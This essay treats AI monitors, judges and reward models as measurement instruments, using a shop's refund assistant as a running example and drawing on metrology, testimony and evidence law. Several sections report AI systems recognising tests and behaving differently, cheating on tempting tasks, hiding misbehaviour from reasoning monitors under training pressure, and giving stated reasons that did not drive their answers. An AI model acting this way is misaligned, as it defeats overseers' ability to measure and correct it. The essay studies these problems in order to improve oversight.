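An oversight signal's calibration applies only to the kinds of text someone tested, the version of the monitor, classifier, reward model or probe they used, and the AI system that produced the text. Unlike a kitchen scale's calibration, it also depends on what people do with the scores. If a developer trains an AI system to avoid flags, an unflagged transcript may no longer mean what it did before.

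### New data

Suppose the shop has two monitors for rule 4, P and Q. In October, half of the breaches occur in short chats and half in long ones. P catches 95% of the breaches in short chats and 65% of those in long chats. Q does the reverse, so each catches 80% overall. In December, long complaints about late presents contain 90 of the month's 100 breaches, so P catches 68 and Q catches 92. If the shop ignores false alarms and still estimates the total by dividing each monitor's count by 0.80, it gets 85 breaches from P and 115 from Q. Neither monitor had changed since October, when their overall error rates were the same.

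P and Q lack what Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, calls *measurement stability*. A learned measurement is stable if

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for any two models m₁ and m₂ that someone trained in equally legitimate ways, any observation o, and any context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The sign ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. Two models are equally legitimate if both follow the stated training procedure and differ only in things that tests of accuracy leave open, such as the sample of training data. A model that estimates the temperature of a surface instead of the air has a different target, so it doesn't count. Robustness tests take one model and vary its input, whereas a stability test keeps the input and varies the model.

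Žliobaitė tested the idea on a public dataset of chemical sensor readings, with two linear models that estimated temperature. Both models used humidity. One also used sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and the other used sensors for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė fitted them to the first 60% of the record, skipped the next 20%, and tested them on the rest. The two had similar squared errors, their prediction intervals contained the true temperature about equally often, and added noise harmed both to a similar degree. Yet the difference between their estimates for the same moment varied systematically with the true temperature.

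Similar overall errors can hide such a pattern. If one model reads 2 °C high on cold days and 2 °C low on hot days, and another does the opposite, both have a mean squared error of 4. Yet the first reads 4 °C higher than the second on cold days and 4 °C lower on hot days.

Žliobaitė concludes that neither output is a valid measurement of temperature, and that the disagreement gives no reason to prefer either model. This seems too strict for temperature, because anyone with a good thermometer can see which model is closer and correct both. The argument is stronger for a property such as "harmful", where there is no trusted instrument to check against. The experiment covers only two models and one dataset, with sensors picked for the demonstration, so it shows that the usual checks can miss instability but not how often they do.

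Žliobaitė's practical advice is good either way. Žliobaitė recommends training several models and comparing their outputs, and choosing the more stable kind of model even if it is somewhat less accurate. The shop could train its classifier five times on different samples of labelled chats and run all five on December's chats. This would give an early warning without new labels, though five classifiers that agree may still share a mistake. A warning is useful because outputs can still look reliable after a subtle change in the data has undermined them, as Žliobaitė observes in the earlier paper on learned instruments.

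### A replaced judge is a new instrument

Laboratories expect their instruments to drift and plan for it. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), published by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes how to choose the time between calibrations. A laboratory sets a first interval and then revises it based on experience. Two of the methods listed are the "staircase" and the control chart. In the staircase method, the laboratory lengthens the interval after a calibration that finds little drift and shortens it after one that finds too much. With a control chart, it plots the results of repeated checks over time and looks for a trend.

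Recalibrating on a fixed schedule suits instruments that wear out gradually. A classifier with fixed weights doesn't wear out, but a judge model accessed through a vendor's service can change overnight, even if its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

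The shop should therefore recalibrate after changes such as a new model version or a reworded prompt, as well as on a schedule. It can also run the monitor on the same 200 labelled chats every Monday and plot the results. This would reveal an unannounced update to the monitor, but not a change in the customers' chats, because an unchanged monitor will keep giving much the same answers to the same 200. Staff have to label some new chats each month to detect a change in the chats.

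Kaplan built a drift check much as a laboratory would, but to detect changes in the AI system under test. The first step is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model. Their true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. Kaplan then fine-tuned a model on medical advice in which a known share of the answers were subtly harmful, and measured how the model's behaviour changed. These known shares serve the same purpose as certified weights. The final step is to state the smallest drift the check would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

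Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would decline extra resources or influence for itself. The check could detect a drift of about 3 percentage points when the model reasoned before answering. Most of the noise came from the model, and 2% to 16% came from the classifier that scored the answers. The table shows how the share of acceptable answers changed compared with a version of the model trained only on correct advice.

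| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A tester who left reasoning on would have detected no drift in the version with 75% harmful advice. If an operator had then switched reasoning off to save money, the model would have behaved very differently. The reasoning setting is therefore a condition of the measurement, and Kaplan recommends reporting it and testing both ways. Readings of the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Kaplan studied two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so drift after an ordinary update may look different.

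When a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, its false alarms cancel in a before-and-after comparison, but the change in the flag rate is the true change multiplied by Youden's J. Kaplan's argument that a judge's biases cancel if they stay the same is therefore nearly right. With a J of 0.78, a 1-point rise in the true rate appears as a rise of 0.78 points. If the vendor replaces the judge between the two measurements, even this scaling by J isn't guaranteed, and the developer has to run the old and new judges on the same transcripts for a while or label new transcripts.

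### When a model recognises a test

Developers often calibrate monitors on transcripts from tests, because in tests they can arrange misbehaviour and know which transcripts contain it. If an AI system can tell a test from real use, it may misbehave more or less often in the test, so the rate of misbehaviour measured there may not hold in real use. Its misbehaviour may also look different. A monitor that catches 90% of the blatant cheating in a test environment might catch half of the cheating in real work, and a correction for missed cases based on the 90% figure would then be wrong.

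Models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each closed family the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked directly, the result shows an ability that models may not use unprompted. Li and colleagues also found that the measurement was flawed because the models were partly reacting to style. Which model had written a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the scores.

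In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes on internal activations distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested.

Counting how often models say they are being tested is a poor way to track test awareness. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within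 a few months.

Anthropic uses internal evidence as well as text: an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test influenced something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this influence in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic's system card for omitting the direction and size of the effect, which readers need to adjust the results. Because the 43% is a judge's tally, the judge's error rates should also be reported.

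The few measurements of the effect don't agree on its direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task built to tempt it, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Gray Swan's 4.1% for Fable 5.2 also comes from scenarios people built, so a buyer should want to know whether the model recognised them.

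Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap. They compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its success rate. Describing the test's purpose changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

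A rate measured in tests can be higher or lower than the rate in real use, so no standard correction can convert one into the other. The developer has to measure how each model's behaviour differs between tests and real use, or calibrate on real conversations.

OpenAI has tried testing models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader with a fixed prompt then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations to check the forecasts from the simulations. The new model appeared to think it was being tested about as rarely in the simulations as in real use.

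Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method usually predicted the direction correctly. But overall it did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast, for a habit called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, while the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulated and the real tools.

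The comparison tests the forecast but not the grader, so a developer who wants to know the true rate of deception still has to label some of the conversations.

### Training against a signal

A developer with a monitor for bad behaviour will be tempted to train the AI system until the monitor stops flagging it. Suppose an assistant breaks a rule 100 times a month and the monitor catches 80 of the breaches. Training removes 76 of the 80 breaches the monitor would have caught and 2 of the 20 it would have missed. There are now 22 breaches a month, which is a real improvement, but the monitor catches 4 of them. Its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 18%, although neither its weights nor the rule has changed. A developer who divides 4 by the old sensitivity will report 5 breaches instead of 22.

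An early experiment measured this effect for reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold" reward model took the place of human raters. The researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels, and then optimised a language model to score well on a proxy. They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point using the KL divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to write a reply than the original model was. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

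R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and is back where it started at d = e^(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the largest gain is about 1.36, at d = 2.7, and nothing is left of it at d = 7.4. The proxy score can go on rising after the gold score has started to fall.

A common safeguard is to penalise the language model for moving too far. In that experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score for a given distance but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

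Later research has found the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to these methods with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of replies, which is an obvious thing for training to exploit, didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that earlier research often took the reward model as given and didn't ask how much optimisation its preference data could support. Answering that question would help with calibration, because it would give developers a limit they could state in advance.

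The 2022 and 2024 experiments share a weakness. Each used one AI model's verdicts as the truth, the gold reward model's in the first and GPT-4's in the second. They show that two signals can diverge under training, but not how far either would diverge from what people think after reading carefully.

Monitors have the same problem. Kaplan cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model during training whenever a monitor detected misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving, but its reasoning came to look harmless. Kaplan also cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but the model stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent.

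Developers can still train on such scores. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5, and the model may well flatter people less as a result. But nobody can use a calibration from before the training to measure how much less. For that, the developer needs new labels for the trained model's outputs, or a second signal that wasn't used in training and is likely to make different mistakes.

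Choosing between versions is a milder kind of optimisation. Suppose ten versions of an assistant all have a true flag rate of 3%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 transcripts. By luck alone, the lowest of the ten results will be about 2.2% on average. If the developer releases that version and reports 2.2%, the figure is too low, even though no training took place. Testing the chosen version again on fresh transcripts removes this bias.

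### Whether thermometers face anything comparable

Even in physics, measuring something can disturb it. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea a little, but the cook can work out by how much from the heat capacities of the two, and repeated measurement doesn't train the tea to produce a high reading without being hot.

Engineered products come closer to the AI case. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The laboratory's gas analysers measured the exhaust correctly, but emissions on the road could not be inferred from those results, as investigators showed by measuring on the road. Test recognition by an AI system is mostly the same kind of failure. Metrologists and statisticians already know that a sample has to represent the population people draw conclusions about, and behaviour in a recognised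 test does not represent behaviour in use. The problem is harder to fix in AI systems because they may also recognise a new test environment, but measuring in real use is still the right remedy.

Training against a signal is a more serious limit to the analogy, because it can change the relation between the indication and the measurand. Nobody can train a room to raise a thermometer's reading without getting warmer. The estate agent's bathroom program is a better comparison. If the town taxed houses by the program's estimate, builders would put in fewer bathrooms, and the formula would fail even in the suburb it was fitted to. A tax based on a surveyor's tape would also change what people build, but the tape would still give the right area.

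The boundary therefore doesn't separate physical instruments from AI. A check of refund messages against the payment log resembles the tape as long as the assistant can't write to the log, because training the assistant on that check mostly pushes it to follow the rule. A monitor that detects deception from signs that usually accompany it, such as a certain tone, resembles the bathroom count. It can be a calibrated instrument while nobody optimises against it, but once somebody does, it stops being one until someone recalibrates it.

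### A declared operating range

Manufacturers of scales print the permitted loads and temperatures on a label or in a leaflet. The provider of an oversight signal could publish similar limits, as Williams and colleagues partly do. Their main figures cover ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and exclude business accounts, the API, the coding product and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts aren't evidence about coding agents in a bank.

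OpenAI's overview *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as separate methods with separate weaknesses, which suggests that each needs its own range. For the shop's finding that a score of about 0.8 means a 38% chance of a breach, give or take 9 points, the declaration might look like this.

| Entry | The shop's declaration |
|---|---|
| Property | Breaches of rule 4, as worded in October |
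| Signal | The vendor's monitor, with its version and prompt on file, for scores from 0.7 to 0.9 |
| System monitored | The October version of the assistant, with its usual tools and reasoning setting |
| Inputs | Refund chats in English from real customers, without attachments |
| Base rate | A share of breaches close to October's |
| Reference | 150 chats labelled by staff, 60 of which the manager reread |
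| Use of the scores | Nobody has trained the assistant on them or used them to choose a version |
| Checks | The same 200 labelled chats every week, and 100 fresh ones every month |
| End of validity | A failed check, or a change to any of the first seven entries |

The entry on how the scores are used is the easiest to leave out, because it concerns the developer's conduct, which no test of the monitor would reveal. A vendor can't fill it in for a customer.

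Some departures from the range do little harm. If only the base rate changes, the shop can recompute the 38% without new labels. But if the vendor replaces the monitor in December, the shop has no figure for the new one. Staff can still use its flags to decide which chats to read, but they should report them only as flags until they have labelled another sample.

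## How an opinion earns reliance

The shop has no error rates yet for the vendor's new monitor, but the monitor attaches a short note to every flag. According to one note, the assistant confirmed a refund too early and then steered the customer away from complaining. Staff can check the timing of the refund against the payment log, but whether the assistant "steered" the customer is a matter of opinion that no log can settle. The manager still has to decide how far to rely on the note.

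### Instruments and witnesses

In "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial" (2006), the philosopher Ernest Sosa argued that relying on an instrument, such as a thermometer, works the same way as relying on a person, such as a stranger who gives directions. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) explains his view that we gain knowledge from a source, whether a satnav or a person, when its outputs regularly follow the truth. We don't first have to work out that the source is reliable. Most drivers know little about how a satnav works and still learn from it where they are.

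Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so we couldn't learn from testimony if that required testimony to be generally reliable. They also object that no instrument is perfectly reliable. Even the best atomic clocks tick at slightly different rates, so metrologists produce standard time from a weighted average of several clocks and recalibrate clocks that drift too far from the others.

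Sosa could answer the objection about testimony by saying that we learn only from speakers who are reliable on the topic. The point about clocks matters more for oversight. A driver can rely on a satnav without thinking about it because other people have already tested and corrected it. Nobody has done that for the new monitor on this shop's chats, so the manager can't rely on it in the same way.

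Philosophers also disagree about whether someone's word is a basic source of justification or needs support from perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers this debate in *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Both positions are plausible for human speakers, since children learn much from adults long before they can check it. It seems clear that a manager needs other evidence before relying on a new monitor.

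Many philosophers hold that only people can testify. Freiman and Miller quote Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that travellers can rely on them, because they relay what is known. The monitor's note, by contrast, relayed no one's knowledge, because nobody at the shop or the vendor knew that the assistant had discouraged a complaint.

Freiman and Miller prefer the term *quasi-testimony* for such outputs. They list four differences from human testimony: machines aren't playful, they keep to scripted contexts, they make different kinds of errors, and they have no moral worth. Language models now write fiction and switch topics easily, so playfulness and scripts no longer separate machines from people. But a manager who knows what mistakes tired employees make still can't assume that a monitor makes the same ones. An employee may also lose their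 job for inventing an accusation. A monitor has nothing comparable to lose, so someone at the shop or the vendor has to answer for its notes.

### When a judge gives reasons

A judge model that explains its verdict is giving something closer to testimony than to a measurement. We usually learn something from a witness's reasons because they helped form the witness's belief, but a language model's stated reasons may have played no part in its verdict. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are old now, so a developer should run a similar test on the judge it uses.

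The shop can test the monitor's reasons by editing copies of chats. Suppose a note objects to a refund message sent at 10:02 because the confirmation didn't arrive until 10:04. Staff change the confirmation time to 10:01 and nothing else. If the flag disappears, the timing affected the verdict; if it stays, something else was enough to produce it. Staff should also change things the notes don't mention. If they reword the messages of 50 rude customers to be polite and 12 of the flags disappear, the customers' tone affects the verdicts, even though it appears in none of the notes.

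Reasons can be useful even if they didn't produce the verdict. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or why. Similarly, the manager can read the passage a note cites and decide whether the assistant discouraged a complaint. The manager is then relying on the passage, not on the monitor, so this gives no support to the notes that nobody checks.

### Opinions in a laboratory report

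ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, separates reported results from "opinions and interpretations". If a laboratory finds 12 micrograms of lead per litre in a sample of tap water, give or take 1, that measurement is a result. If the limit is 10, the laboratory may add that the water fails, which the standard calls a statement of conformity. It must then document its decision rule, taking into account the risk of wrongly passing or failing a sample.

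The laboratory may also write that the lead probably comes from old pipes. This is an opinion, and it may be what the customer most wants to know. The standard allows it only if it follows from results for the item tested, the report identifies it as an opinion, and the laboratory documents its basis. Only people whom the laboratory has authorised to give opinions may release it.

The shop could divide its monthly report on the assistant in the same way.

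| Part of the report | Example | What the shop keeps on file |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 2.9% of refund chats broke rule 4, give or take 0.5 points | The calibration and the uncertainty budget |
| Statement of conformity | This exceeds the shop's limit of 2% | The decision rule, including how it treats the margin |
| Opinion | The assistant seems to discourage complaints | The chats behind the opinion, the reasoning, and the name of the person who stands by it |

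The name of the person who adopts the opinion is the hardest entry to fill in properly. A monitor can draft the opinion, but a person has to adopt it, and a manager who signs 40 notes without reading them doesn't make them more reliable.

### Machine evidence in court

American courts also have special requirements for opinions. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

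Proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, was meant to close this gap. Under the draft, machine output offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

It is hard to say which instruments are simple. One suggestion was to exempt machines that the public has access to and knows to be reliable. The committee tentatively rejected this because it didn't want the rule's coverage to depend on public opinion.

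In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) described a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence and no longer mentions simple instruments. The draft exempts facts that a court can judicially notice, which are broadly those that nobody can reasonably dispute. According to the accompanying note, the exemption includes cases where nobody can reasonably dispute the reliability of the AI process itself. This is a better test than simplicity, because a very simple program can still be unreliable, as the estate agent's bathroom program was.

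Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The note lists questions for judges to consider, including these:

- Did the validation take place in circumstances similar to the case at hand?
- Has anyone independent of the developer evaluated the system?
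- Can others reproduce or audit the output?

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party relying on that result hasn't shown the method to be reliable. An expert could still establish reliability by describing how developers trained the system and showing that it rarely errs.

The committee remains concerned that lawyers can't cross-examine an AI system. It also considers the hearsay rule, which restricts testimony about what someone else said, a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to question the original speaker. Bellin instead proposes to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts would use the existing hearsay framework to decide which ones to admit. Parts of that framework may not transfer well. For example, courts admit some statements that harm the speaker's own interests because people seldom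 invent such things, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot. The exception for routine business records seems a better fit.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The committee decided in May to take no action for now and to consult experts in the autumn. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from LCJ, which lobbies on civil litigation, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

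### Track records and blind comparisons

An opinion can have a known error rate even if nobody can explain how the expert reaches it. Fingerprint examiners compare marks by eye and can't fully state the rule they follow. For *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners pairs of prints whose sources the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same person. They knew they were in a study, so their error rates in real cases may differ.

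When nobody knows the answer in advance, it may become clear later. The shop could ask the monitor for the probability that each customer will make a formal complaint within 30 days, and score the forecasts against what happens. If 10% of customers complain, always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09. If the monitor gets a better score of 0.07 over several hundred chats, its forecasts probably reflect useful information in those chats.

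Acting on the forecasts makes them harder to score. If staff apologise to every customer who is forecast to be likely to complain, fewer of those customers will complain, and the forecasts will look too high. The shop can avoid this by leaving a random third of customers to the normal process and scoring only the forecasts for that group. Even then, a good record of predicting complaints is only weak evidence that the monitor can detect evasive behaviour.

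No later event will show whether the assistant steered a customer away from complaining, so the shop can compare the monitor with an experienced employee. Both write notes on the same 60 chats, and a colleague puts the notes into one format so that their style doesn't reveal the author. A second expert reads each chat and picks the better note. Suppose the expert prefers the employee's note in 24 chats and the monitor's in 21, and sees no difference in 15. The shop already acts on the employee's notes, so it has some reason to act on the monitor's too. But the monitor's share of the 45 preferences is 47%, give or take about 15 points, so one of them could still be clearly better, and they could both be wrong about the same chats.

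### A validation argument for an open-ended monitor

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the psychometrician Michael Kane explains how to combine different kinds of evidence. He asks evaluators to write down each inference that leads from a performance to a decision, and to test the most doubtful ones. In a driving test, the examiner scores the candidate's driving. The licensing authority assumes that the candidate would have scored similarly with another examiner or on another route, and that people with such scores drive safely on their own. It then concludes that licensing these people does more good than harm. If any of these inferences fails, the decision is unsupported, however good the evidence for the others.

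Suppose the shop asks its monitor to pick the 40 chats, out of 2,000 a week, that the manager would most want to read. Nobody has listed what the manager should want to read, because the point is to catch things no one has thought of. The shop wants to claim that reading these 40 chats is a good use of the manager's time, so it tests four inferences over four weeks.

Staff check the monitor's notes by comparing all 160 with the chats. The monitor described the passage accurately in 150 of them and attributed the customer's words to the assistant in the other 10. The notes are accurate enough to guide someone reading the chats, but not to replace the chats.

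When staff rerun the monitor on one week's chats, it picks 31 of the same 40. That would be poor consistency for a measuring instrument, but it does little harm here because the manager finds the nine new chats about as useful as the nine they replaced.

To test whether the picked chats are more often worth reading, staff mix the 160 picks with 160 chats chosen at random from the rest and remove the notes. The manager, who doesn't know which chats were picked, judges 56 of the picks (35%) and 4 of the random chats (2.5%) worth reading.

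The manager could have used a simpler method, searching for large refunds and the word "complaint". That search also produces 40 chats a week, and the manager finds 32 of 160 (20%) worth reading. A higher share of the monitor's chats are worth reading, by more than chance would easily explain, and the monitor costs little to run.

The evidence supports the claim, at least for this manager and this version of the assistant. It doesn't support concluding that the assistant behaved well in a week when the monitor found little. The monitor's picks contain about 14 worthwhile chats a week. If 2.5% of the other 1,960 chats are also worth reading, the manager misses about 49. Because the random sample contained only 4 worthwhile chats, the number missed could be from about 14 to 123.

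The shop has measured the share of picks that one manager finds worth reading, which is 35%, give or take 7 points. That figure measures the monitor's usefulness, but each note is still an opinion about a chat.

### Forty-five questions about a judge

The shop could record all this on the documentation cards that Chehbouni and colleagues proposed in September 2026. The five cards contain 45 questions about the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the prototyping, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. They follow earlier forms for documenting datasets and models.

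Developers can easily skip some of the questions, such as whether the concept should be evaluated at all and whose values the criteria embed. On the prototyping card, developers record which models and prompts they tried and when they stopped making changes, so a reader can see whether the final judge was the best of two versions or of two hundred. Chehbouni and colleagues also recommend running a pilot on both random and difficult cases, and comparing the effects of using the judge with those of plausible alternatives, as the shop did with its word search.

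In measurement theory, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context, so the shop's four weeks of evidence would not validate the same monitor for a bank. The cards also address the common mistake of assuming that a judge validated in one study can be used anywhere.

The cards set no pass mark, so a vendor could answer every question honestly and still sell a judge that is useless for the buyer's purpose. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest that moderate agreement with a reference may be acceptable if it matches the state of the art or suits the intended use. Only the second reason is good, because the best judge available may still be too poor for the decision. Chehbouni and colleagues also offer no test of whether people who fill in the cards end up with better judges.

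### Whether the word "measurement" adds anything

Chehbouni and colleagues draw on the *adequacy-for-purpose* view from the philosophy of science, which holds that people should assess a model by how well it serves a particular user and purpose, given the target, method and circumstances. A deflationary view of measurement goes further and holds that only documented adequacy matters. On that view, once the shop has good evidence that its monitor helps the manager, calling the monitor's output a "measurement" adds nothing.

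The open-ended monitor is useful to the manager even though it doesn't measure any defined property of the chats. If the manager is worried about rude replies, even a perfectly calibrated check of rule 4 is useless. Arguing about whether to call a signal a measurement or an opinion can also waste time that people could spend reading transcripts.

The deflationary view works well for decisions inside the shop but less well for figures that outsiders will use. Suppose an insurer asks this shop and a competitor how many chats their monitors flag, in order to compare their assistants. The open-ended monitor always picks 40 out of 2,000 chats, so its flag rate is 2% no matter how the assistant behaves. The shop could also send the insurer its validation argument, but that argument is about what one manager finds worth reading.

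For rule 4, the two shops can agree on the wording, exchange labelled chats and correct their flag rates for their own monitors' errors. The insurer can then compare the two rates and their margins without knowing why either shop bought a monitor, and it can ask someone else to check them. Maul and colleagues trace public trust in measurement to this kind of openness. They warn that if people can call anything a measurement, the word "becomes simply a rhetorical device".

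A deflationist can reply that comparing shops is just another purpose, and that the five tests describe what a signal needs to be adequate for it. That seems correct, but it also gives the label "measurement" a use. If the shop calls its rule 4 rate a measurement, the insurer should be able to infer that the rate passes all five tests, without reading 45 answers about the shop's purposes. The insurer can infer this only if shops reserve the word for signals that pass. The manager's worry about discouraged complaints can still go in the report to the insurer, under the heading "Opinions", with the chats that prompted it.
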